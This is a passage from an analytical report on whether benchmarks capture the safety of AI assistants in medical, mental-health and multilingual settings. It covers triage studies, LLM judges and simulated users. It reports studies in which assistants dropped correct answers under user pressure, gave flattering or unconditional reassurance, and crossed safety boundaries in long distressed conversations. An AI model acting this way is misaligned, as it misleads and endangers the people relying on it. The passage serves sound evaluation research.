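| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus | above 89.6 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | −2.1 |
| GPT | above 89.6 | 88.0 | −21.1 |

The order on HealthBench is the exact reverse of the physicians' order, although Claude and Gemini were nearly tied in the physicians' ranking. The physicians' study used newer versions of two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the columns don't cover quite the same systems.

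The choice of questions could explain part of the reversal. The company behind OpenEvidence had tuned it for the kind of question its users ask, and also produced and sent out the surveys. But physicians also preferred OpenEvidence on a sample of HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin, 14.1 points on accuracy.

Answer length probably explains some of GPT-5.5's low score. Its answer was shorter in 83.4 per cent of its comparisons, and every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was longer. Length explains much less of OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because all three gave answers of similar length. Some physicians may also have preferred OpenEvidence out of habit, since about half had accounts with it and its lead was smaller among those who didn't.

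The grading method is another possible cause. Under a rubric, a reply earns credit for each listed point, while a physician comparing two answers can weigh anything in them. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which direct comparisons were more accurate than rubrics, especially in expert fields. But their own physicians agreed with each other only modestly, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities they judged and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify.

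Neither study shows which system is safer or how many patients each would harm. One reviewer in the *Nature Medicine* paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) accepted that the paper's first version might be right about high benchmark scores, but found "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions. Spichak, who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, says there is a shortage of independent evaluations and of evidence about whether these systems improve patients' outcomes.

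### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Particular errors harm patients, and an overall score can hide how serious those errors are. Suppose two assistants each advise 100 people on how soon to see a doctor.

| Assistant | Right | Missed emergencies | Too urgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 85 | 0 | 15 |

A is more accurate. But if one missed emergency does as much harm as r unnecessary urgent visits, A's errors do as much harm as 2r + 8 unnecessary visits, and B's do as much as 15. B is therefore safer whenever r is greater than 3.5, and most people would put the harm of missing a suicidal crisis far higher than that. A would be the better choice in a task where a false alarm does nearly as much harm as a miss. An auditor can't use accuracy to tell which assistant is safer without also deciding how much harm each kind of error does.

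Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, measured both kinds of error. They used GPT-5.4 to write 112 psychiatric cases, and a psychiatrist checked them all. The cases were split evenly among four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. For each case, the chatbots received a single message describing it and had to choose a level. The cases were long and detailed, but each was in effect a multiple-choice question with four options.

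The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 per cent), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They often recognized that the person was getting much worse, but treated the case as less urgent because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. However, 97.1 per cent of all wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots were right in only 19.6 per cent of cases that needed assessment within a week, which is worse than guessing.

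Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms. A chatbot that sent everyone for immediate assessment would miss no emergencies but have an accuracy of 25 per cent. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 42.0 to 71.8 per cent, and some of that variation therefore reflects how cautious they were rather than how well they understood the cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency similarly but set different thresholds between urgency levels.

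Better accuracy also didn't reliably mean fewer missed emergencies. The newer of two Gemini Pro models was 25 points more accurate than the older one, but it recognized one fewer of the 28 emergencies. A difference of one case isn't evidence of a decline, but it does show that a large gain in overall accuracy can come entirely from the less dangerous cases. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so their stated confidence didn't help identify these errors.

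The answer format made little difference. In another version of the test, the chatbots wrote a one-sentence recommendation without seeing the four levels, and an LLM judge assigned a level to each reply. The chatbots recognized 96.2 per cent of emergencies, compared with 94.4 per cent when they chose from the list, and were again much more likely to be too cautious than not cautious enough. So an auditor could have used the multiple-choice version to learn how chatbots handle a fully described psychiatric case.

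The test's messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to choose the right level. But few people in a crisis would describe their case so fully. In Bean and colleagues' study, more than half of the sampled conversations began without such facts. A psychiatric chatbot also has to recognize when to ask about something, such as access to a weapon, which this test never required.

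Results from one kind of medical advice may not carry over to another. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 60 mostly non-psychiatric cases with a similar urgency scale. ChatGPT Health missed 51.6 per cent of emergencies, and OpenEvidence missed 12.5 per cent on the same cases. OpenEvidence missed 25 per cent when the description gave only symptoms, but none when it also gave objective clinical data. The 5.5 per cent from the psychiatric test would have greatly underestimated either product's overall miss rate on these cases. Three of the psychiatric study's researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, although they tested none of its products.

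### The user's state of mind

A factually correct reply can still be wrong for the person who receives it. Pombal and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to build MindEval, which tests this in conversations about mental health. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 50 patients, each with a detailed life history, and each of 12 models acted as the therapist. An LLM judge scored whole conversations from 1 to 6 on five qualities, including clinical competence and the relationship with the patient.

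No model averaged 4 or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 3.83, and the smallest Qwen3 model had the lowest, 2.16. Models did worse with patients who had severe symptoms, and considerably worse when a conversation ran to 40 messages instead of 20. A psychologist objected that in one conversation the model had offered four options to a severely depressed patient with little energy. The same list might have suited someone less ill.

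Measures of general capability predicted these scores inconsistently. The largest models mostly did well, and the top four all reasoned at length before replying. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 2.82, below the non-reasoning version's 3.48. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also did slightly better than the 27-billion one. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

MindEval leaves out people at immediate risk of harming themselves or others. In early trials, the models either responded safely to such cases or refused to discuss them, so their scores barely differed. A high MindEval score therefore doesn't show how a model handles emergencies, and a good triage score likewise doesn't show whether an assistant can support someone through weeks of depression. The psychologists also found the simulated patients too cooperative, because they shared information quickly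 and accepted most suggestions.

An assistant can also fail because it doesn't account for something the user said earlier. In *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024), users mentioned a severe allergy, phobia, physical limitation or trauma in their first message. After three trivia questions, they asked whether to do something that this made dangerous. The ten models often recommended it anyway, particularly when the user added that a partner or friend would love to do it. These models are now outdated, but the design can separate medical knowledge from its use in a conversation, which a medical exam can't. An assistant might correctly answer that a dairy allergy can kill and still recommend a cheese tasting to someone who mentioned the allergy four messages earlier.

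### Safety over a long conversation

An assistant might not give a harmful reply until the user has asked for comfort many times. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 in simulated mental-health conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients whose distress gradually increased, and judged whether the assistant crossed a boundary, for example by promising a good outcome, acting as a therapist or approving of self-harm.

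The assistants crossed a boundary in 87.3 per cent of conversations, on average at about the ninth turn. When the simulated patients adapted to each reply, the rate was almost the same, but the violations came sooner, on average between the fourth and fifth turns. About half of the violations were unconditional reassurance, such as telling an anxious person that they would definitely be fine. Such reassurance can be harmful even if it turns out to be true, because people with panic or obsessive-compulsive disorder may come to depend on it.

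An assistant with a constant 10 per cent risk of a violation at each turn would commit at least one in about 88 per cent of 20-turn conversations, so a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that an assistant gets worse as a conversation continues. With a constant risk, however, the average first violation would come at about the seventh turn. The observed average was later, which suggests that the risk rose as the patients' distress increased. In either case, a test of first replies would have missed most of the violations. The patients were designed to press on these boundaries, and excessive reassurance was counted the same as approval of self-harm, so the 87.3 per cent isn't an estimate of how often real users come to harm.

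OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) found that safe first replies did not reliably predict safe behavior when a hostile user persisted over many turns.

### Single-turn and multi-turn scores for young users

A single-turn safety test could still be useful if it ranked assistants in the right order. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn tests on 13 openly available models, several of them from 2024. The single-turn test had 715 questions in Chinese about situations teenagers might face, and the multi-turn test had 100 conversations of four messages each. An LLM judge scored the replies from −2, for clearly helping with something dangerous, to +2, for recognizing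 the risk and offering practical help.

Many of the conversations seem harmless if the model considers only the last message. In one, a teenager wants to send a livestreamer more gifts that evening to move up a ranking of fans. A safe reply has to take into account that the teenager had earlier admitted to borrowing from a classmate and secretly taking the family's money to pay for gifts.

Across 13 models, average scores on the single-question and conversation tests had a rank correlation of 0.732. This is good evidence that single-turn safety scores help predict safety in longer conversations, although with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Several models ranked differently on the two tests. For example, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single questions to first in conversation, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The tests cover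 different situations, so some of these changes may be due to the content of the questions rather than the length of the conversation.

Even the models with the best averages had serious weaknesses in particular areas. InternLM2.5-20B ranked first on single questions, but its replies made the risk worse to some degree on 12 of the 15 questions about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. Every other model's replies did so on at least nine. GLM-4-32B ranked first in conversation, but it failed in six of ten conversations in which the user built up a relationship with it and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy.

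The judge was probably somewhat too strict. A human checked 150 of its scores and disagreed with 40. In 38 of those 40, the judge had given the lower score. Correcting for this might reduce the number of failures, but it would probably not remove a problem that all 13 models shared. A school could reasonably use the single-turn scores to rule out the weakest models. It would then have to test the rest on the specific dangers its pupils face, and might find that none is safe enough to advise a pupil about meeting a stranger.

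## Do English results hold in other languages?

Suppose the parent of the coughing child writes in Swahili. The assistant may pick the right age limit for honey on an English test but get it wrong in Swahili. It may state the limit correctly but so gently that she misses it, or retract it when she objects. Or it may give sound advice but refer her to an American helpline. An assistant could do well on an English test and still have all three problems, which concern knowledge, conversational conduct, and fit with local institutions and norms. Translating the test addresses only the first, because the assistant still answers with a letter and the questions still cover what their English-speaking writers thought worth asking.

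### Translating the questions

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of MMLU in 42 languages, including Swahili, produced by professional, volunteer and machine translation. Reviewers checked 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and marked 28 per cent as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. Of the questions that depended on a region, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. The instructions for one subject, Moral Scenarios, are to apply the moral standards of the United States. So a model that understands Swahili well may still get questions like these wrong in the Swahili version.

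This bias varies by subject. Reviewers marked 68 per cent of the humanities questions, about 3 per cent of the science and mathematics questions, and none of the clinical knowledge questions. A translated medical test is therefore less affected, since the age at which a child can safely eat honey, for example, doesn't depend on where the child lives.

Singh and colleagues also compared how 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranked on the marked questions, the unmarked ones and the whole sample. Relative to the whole sample, the marked questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes and the unmarked ones 3.4. This comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. The unmarked questions make up 72 per cent of the sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one. The marked questions number only about 800 and come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, so some of the changes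 may reflect chance or subject matter.

Translation can also introduce errors. For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to translate 11,829 questions from the harder, ten-option MMLU-Pro into 28 other languages and revise the translations. A second model checked for discrepancies, and professional translators then rated 280 questions in each of 15 languages. Their average rating for accuracy was 4.90 out of 5 for Korean but 4.06 for Yoruba, a West African language, so a low test score in Yoruba may partly reflect translation errors. Human translations can be poor too. *Pushback in a Haystack*, a study of how models correct users, used a version of MMLU that OpenAI says was professionally translated, but native speakers on the research team found poor translations in Hindi.

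### Accuracy and rankings

Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | English | Average of 29 languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 71.5 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.9 | 61.1 |

The gaps in some languages are much larger than the average. Some models scored as low as 0.6 per cent in certain African languages. Random guessing among ten options would give about 10 per cent, so these models must usually have failed to give an answer the scorer could read. GPT-4o's English score is also suspicious, because it scored higher in German, at 69.6 per cent. A problem with the prompt or the scoring is a more likely explanation than better knowledge in German.

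Defenders of English tests can point out that the stronger models' scores fell much less outside English. DeepSeek-R1's average was 4 points below its English score, while Phi-4's was almost 22 points below. Newer results show a similar pattern. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) gave three models 100 Global-MMLU questions in each of six languages. GPT-5.4 mini scored 84 per cent in English and between 76 and 80 per cent in Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The gap between the best and worst language was 8 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 21 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

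English rankings also hold fairly well in other languages. For eleven of the models that Xuan and colleagues tested, excluding the Qwen3 family, the rank correlation between English scores and 29-language averages is 0.85. The three models that Pokharel and Agrawal tested ranked in the same order in all six languages, both on Global-MMLU and on a test of common misconceptions.

But these comparisons include models of very different strength. GPT-4.1 and the two DeepSeek models were within 0.3 points of each other in English, but their averages across languages were 5 points apart. Phi-4 beat Llama 3.3 by almost 6 points in English and trailed it by almost 6 points on average across languages. A hospital whose patients speak many languages could have chosen the wrong model from the English scores.

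The evidence that gaps are shrinking is also much better for some languages than for others. All six languages in Pokharel and Agrawal's study have plenty of text to train on, and each score has a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.4 mini's results make a large gap in Spanish unlikely, but they don't show how well it would answer in Swahili.

Missing knowledge may not explain all of the remaining gap. When Pokharel and Agrawal prompted GPT-5.4 mini to translate each question into English, reason in English and then answer in the original language, its average on Global-MMLU rose from 79.5 to 87.8 per cent. But the prompt also made the model reason before answering, so the switch to English may explain little of the gain.

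### Certainty and reliance

A model can be almost equally accurate in two languages but express certainty differently. Findings in English already give little reason to trust calibration scores as a guide to hedging. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same MMLU questions in five languages, about 59 per cent of its certainty phrases in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think", compared with 4 per cent in English. In Mandarin, 80 per cent expressed near-total certainty. These differences broadly match how linguists describe the languages, so a Japanese "I think" may signal less doubt than an English one.

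GPT-4o's firmly worded answers were wrong more often in other languages than in English. The error rate for these answers was 11 per cent in English, about 15 per cent in German and Japanese, 16 per cent in French and 18 per cent in Mandarin. An auditor who checked only English would have underestimated the error rate in the other four languages.

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and asked them to decide whether to rely on the model for 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants relied on firmly worded answers 66 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French, 62 per cent in German and 79 per cent in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which reduced the benefit of the extra hedging.

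The researchers multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk that a person relies on a firmly worded answer that is wrong:

English: 0.113 × 0.663 ≈ 7.5 per cent

Japanese: 0.149 × 0.789 ≈ 11.7 per cent

The result is only a rough guide. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, and the calculation assumes people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. It also covers only firmly worded answers, which leaves out most of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese because they were hedged. Still, the study shows that a well-chosen English hedge may not have the same effect on readers when translated word for word.

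### Right answers under pressure

Studies of sycophancy often count how many answers a model changes when the user objects. Pokharel and Agrawal argue that this count mixes two problems, because the model may be dropping a correct answer or may have been unable to answer correctly in that language in the first place. They sort each trial by whether the first answer was correct and whether the model kept it. They call a correct answer "robust" if the model keeps it and "true sycophancy" if the model changes it. A wrong answer is "honest uncertainty" if the model keeps it and "uninformed deference" if the model changes it.

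In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions in each of two languages, and the user objects every time.

| Language | Right, kept | Right, dropped | Wrong, kept | Wrong, changed | Total changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 45 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Y | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The model changes 40 answers in each language. In X it changes 35 of its 80 right answers, so it needs to resist pressure better. In Y it changes only 10 of its 40 right answers, and its main problem is a lack of knowledge. If two in five of the changed wrong answers become right, roughly as in the real experiment, accuracy falls from 80 to 47 per cent in X but rises from 40 to 42 per cent in Y.

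The last category therefore has a misleading name. Pokharel and Agrawal's simulated users told the model that it was incorrect, claimed that most people disagreed, asked whether it was sure, or made an emotional appeal, but they didn't suggest a particular wrong answer. When the model's first answer was wrong, the user was right to object, and reconsidering was the correct response.

The next table shows the results on Global-MMLU in English and Japanese. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show the share of all questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the objection.

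| Model | Right at first, English (%) | Right at first, Japanese (%) | Right answers dropped, English (%) | Right answers dropped, Japanese (%) | Right and kept, English (%) | Right and kept, Japanese (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 44 | 68 | 51 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73 | 52 | 63 | 25 | 27 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84 | 78 | 25 | 30 | 63 | 55 |

Qwen answered more questions correctly in English but gave up its right answers much more often after an objection, so its accuracy after an objection was higher in Japanese. The same pattern appeared on the misconceptions test, where it gave up 64 per cent of its right answers in English and 10 per cent in Japanese. The three models ranked in the same order by accuracy in both languages, but not by sycophancy rate, because Qwen gave up right answers less often than GPT-5.4 mini in Japanese. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1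 date from 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini's small difference between the two languages could be due to chance.

Averaged over the six languages, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 48 per cent of its right answers on Global-MMLU when the user flatly told it that it was wrong, but only 14 to 18 per cent under the other three kinds of pressure. An auditor who translated only "Are you sure?" would miss the model's main weakness in every language. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would defend an answer in their own words.

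### Corrections that users miss

A user may also mention something false while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned wrong options from translated MMLU questions into false statements. In some prompts, a student mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or study resources. In others, a professor mentioned it while asking for academic papers.

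The models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of their replies to these requests, but often only indirectly, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that pushed back never plainly said the statement was wrong. About 29 per cent of all replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, although earlier research described compliments as more restrained in South Asia than in the United States.

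Indirect wording can be appropriate, since speakers of some languages expect it. The researchers therefore asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate false statements before and after reading a reply. For English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly rejected the statement reliably lowered their belief in it. For Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed something first and then pushed back indirectly had a significant effect. A grader who required explicit rejection in every language would have marked down the replies that worked for Chinese speakers.

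With three languages and four kinds of reply, each group had only about 25 people. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the others, so the difference may not come from language alone. Even after reading explicit corrections, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7 per cent of the time, and German speakers 43.8 per cent. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the pushback took up two or three of those lines, so many readers may have missed it.

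Other studies conflict on which languages models do worst in. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites two studies that found more sycophancy outside English and one that found models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English. An auditor therefore can't estimate reliability in other languages by lowering English scores by a fixed amount.

### Local services and sources

Even an accurate, well-worded reply can fail if its advice doesn't fit where the user lives. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish and US English. A language model plays a person seeking help, and an LLM judge scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on each of 19 qualities. Unlike a translated exam question, the Mexican Spanish test checks whether the chatbot recognizes indirect signs of despair, such as "ya no le veo sentido" ("I don't see the point any more"),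 and offers Mexican crisis services, such as Línea de la Vida, instead of the American 988 line.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 8.79, 8.63 and 8.05 in Mexican Spanish. But over five runs of the same scenario, Claude's score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. Chacón Sartori tested the models without instructions that a Mexican service might add, such as a list of local helplines, so a finished product could do better.

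Chacón Sartori built the English half of the test but didn't run it, so the results can't show whether these models do worse in Spanish. The ranking also depended on how strictly the judge scored, and Claude came first under stricter criteria. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf. None of the three models above is a MindSurf product, but the company developed one of the two undisclosed systems used in a small check that compared the judge with psychologists.

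*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources cited in AI replies in English and six other languages. In June and July 2026, the researchers asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental-health questions, including one about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts. Replies cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi replies cited no sources. Perplexity cited about the same number in every language, so the decline isn't inevitable.

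For Spanish questions, only 11.3 per cent of citations led to sites with a national domain from a Spanish-speaking country. Counting Spanish-language pages hosted elsewhere raised the share to 46.2 per cent, largely because the products cited translated pages on US government sites. Someone in Bogotá may find a good explanation of depression on such pages, but not where to get treatment. The researchers queried the products from the United States, which may have influenced the results. They also asked only three questions per language and didn't check whether the sources supported the answers.

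### When English does worse

Models don't always converse better in English than in other languages. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models that interviewed simulated patients before a doctor's appointment. It measured how much of the information listed in diagnostic guidelines a model collected, and whether a second model could diagnose the illness from the interview. It compared Korean and English using three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

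The Korean interviews covered more of the guidelines, but the English ones led to more accurate diagnoses. The models tended to ask repeatedly about one symptom in English and about a wider range in Korean. A hospital might prefer the Korean interviews if it wanted a thorough record for its doctors, or the English ones if it wanted a likely diagnosis.

The diagnosis result may be partly due to the second model, GPT-4o mini, which read the interviews and may do so better in English. Qwen 2.5 is also out of date, and the simulated patients chose from options that the interviewing model offered. The study is good evidence that language can change how a model conducts an interview, but weak evidence about what current assistants do in Korean.

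### Format and language together

Adding the accuracy a model loses without answer options in English to the accuracy it loses on a translated multiple-choice test may not predict how well it answers in its own words in another language. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent in English with options, 80 per cent in English without them, and 75 per cent in Swahili with them. Subtracting 10 points for the format and 15 for the language gives a predicted score of 65 per cent in Swahili without options. The real score might be 50, because the model might recognize the right Swahili option but be unable to write a clear Swahili answer. If the options were badly translated, the real score could instead be above 65, since removing the options would also remove the translation errors in them.

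Measuring this would require asking the same questions in both languages, with and without options, which none of the studies above did. *Pushback in a Haystack* comes closest, because it presented the same translated statements in the open requests and in a direct question about whether they were true. Models generally pushed back less in the open requests, though two Qwen 3.5 models showed little difference. So in other languages too, a direct fact check can overstate how often a model will correct a user. But neither kind of prompt had lettered options, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

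The evidence on conduct is thinnest for languages with little training text. *Pushback in a Haystack* left Hindi and Yoruba out of its experiment with readers because the models didn't consistently write natural-sounding replies in them, a failure that no multiple-choice test would reveal. Global-MMLU and MMLU-ProX both include Swahili, but none of these studies of wording, pressure, interviews or local sources includes it.

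## Are the open-ended alternatives better measurements?

Open-ended dialogue has no answer key or fixed question, so something else has to decide what the user says next and which replies are good. Large tests usually use language models for both, because paying people is slow and expensive. Simulated conversations are much more like real use than multiple-choice questions are, but their scores can still fail at any of Kane's four steps. The scoring step is often the weakest, although it is the strongest for multiple-choice tests.

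### How LLM judges grade

A pairwise judge picks the better of two replies to the parent of the coughing child, so one reply wins even if both recommend honey without asking the child's age. A judge that scores replies one at a time, say from 1 to 10, can give both a low mark, but it has to decide what separates a 6 from an 8. A rubric like HealthBench's leaves less room for interpretation, but the assistant loses no points for missing a danger that the rubric omits.

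How often LLM judges agree with people varies with the task and the raters' expertise. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which strong judges, now long obsolete, matched human preferences on general chat more than 80 per cent of the time. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), people agreed with each other about as often. A judge's scores can also be consistent without being valid. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

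*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) provides early evidence that LLM judges can disagree with experts about the quality of a conversation. Three experts rated 100 short dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and the LLM judges' ratings correlated with theirs at no more than 0.27 for coherence and 0.43 for common sense. The judges did almost perfectly on fluency, but the experts had found every dialogue fluent, so a judge that rated everything fluent would have done just as well.

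Newer judges still tend to approve too much. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 models to predict whether real users of a Chinese assistant had reacted well or badly to a reply. Half of the reactions were good, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 75.3 per cent correct. It recognized 89.1 per cent of the replies that users had reacted well to, but only 61.5 per cent of the others. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 99.7 and 11.6 per cent, so it is nearly useless for finding bad replies.

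Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. The order of two replies can change a pairwise verdict, but an auditor can catch this by running each pair in both orders. Judges also tend to favor longer replies, and text written by themselves or related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses why this last bias is hard to measure. A judge may prefer its own family's replies because they are better. Tasks with checkable answers can separate bias from a real difference in quality. Some of the preference may come from how familiar the text is to the judge, in which case using a judge from another company would reduce the bias but not remove it.

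Several remedies for the flaws of LLM judges help somewhat. In one study, a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge did. In another, yes-or-no checklists raised agreement. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to switch off a judge's position and length biases, but an auditor can use it only with access to the model's internals.

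### A judge that is wrong one time in ten

Suppose that assistant A handles 82 per cent of conversations well and assistant B handles 80 per cent, and that the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 10 per cent of them. If p is the true share of good conversations, the judge reports on average:

reported share = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A gets 75.6 per cent and B gets 74.0, so the two-point gap shrinks to 1.6 and becomes harder to tell from chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, an auditor would need about 6,000 conversations per assistant with a perfect judge and about 11,600 with this one. A judge with Claude Opus 4.7's error rates in UXBench would shrink the gap to about one point.

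Random errors affect both assistants alike, but a judge that favours long replies could reverse the ranking if B writes them. The judge might still be wrong about 10 in every 100 conversations. If it wrongly passes five of A's conversations and wrongly fails five, A's score stays at 82 per cent. If it wrongly passes seven of B's and wrongly fails three, B's score rises from 80 to 84 per cent. B now leads by two points, and more conversations would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong ranking. An overall agreement rate of 90 per cent would not reveal this bias, so people need to check a sample of each assistant's conversations separately.

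### The rubric can change the winner

Chacón Sartori measured how much the rubric matters in EMPATH, the test of emotional-support chatbots. The standard rubric describes broad bands of the 1-to-10 scale. For crisis detection, for example, a 7 or 8 means the chatbot recognizes most warning signs and asks relevant safety questions. A strict version replaces the bands with five yes-or-no checks for each quality, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one question about safety. The score is the share of checks passed, times ten.

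The same judge graded the same 57 conversations under a standard rubric and a strict one, and the average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14 under the strict rubric. The score for clinical appropriateness fell from 7.7 to 4.0, while scores for five of the 19 qualities rose. GPT-5.5 narrowly led Claude Opus 4.7 under the standard rubric but trailed it 6.95 to 7.63 under the strict one.

Chacón Sartori concludes that loosely anchored scoring inflates scores for the qualities that need the most interpretation. That is plausible, but no clinicians scored these conversations, and the strict rubric may be too harsh, since one failed check lowers a score by two points. The result is more convincing as a warning about relying on agreement between judges. Under the standard rubric, a second judge from another company came within one point of the first on 93 per cent of scores and ranked the three models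 in the same order, but this agreement gave no sign that a different rubric would change the winner.

Human graders aren't always a reliable standard either. In a separate check, two psychologists compared pairs of EMPATH transcripts and agreed in 47 per cent of 17 comparisons, about what chance would produce. A judge model agreed with one of them 76 per cent of the time and with the other 60 per cent. Agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other may therefore be a very easy test for a judge model to pass.

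### Simulated users and real customers

Researchers simulate a user by giving a language model a role, a goal and some facts, and having it write the user's next message after each of the assistant's replies. In τ-Bench, the role might be a customer who wants to return part of an order. Before trusting the results, an auditor has to compare what the simulated user reveals, when it gives up and how it objects with how real people behave.

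Changing the model that simulates the user can change an assistant's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0 per cent of 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer, and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 was. An auditor who saw those scores for two different agents might mistake the gap for a difference in quality.

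The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success, from no successes in five runs to five. The agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with American participants, not far from the simulated average of 50 per cent, but the match was much worse on particular tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated runs. Luck may explain some of the first gap, because the agent can fail a task five times in a row without the task being impossible, but it is a less likely explanation for the second.

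The simulation also matched real results less closely for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone in 62.2 per cent of the real conversations and 40.0 per cent of the simulated ones. A reliable assistant has to cope with the way people misread instructions and leave things out.

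Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-Bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. One likely reason is that simulators give more information than people do. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only the name Sarah, while a simulated one opens with her full name, email address, order number and order date. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. A simulator like this is unlikely to leave out details the assistant needs, such as a child's age.

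Better instructions may not fix the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The four simulators that other researchers had trained for such roles did no better than general-purpose models.

It is also unclear what a simulation should be checked against. People rated as successful 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed τ-Bench's automatic check, and they rated a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. The check may be too rigid, but customers can't see whether the agent changed the right record in the database.

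Neither study settles whether simulators rank assistants correctly, which is often what an auditor most wants to know. Both mainly used a single agent.

### How simulated users object

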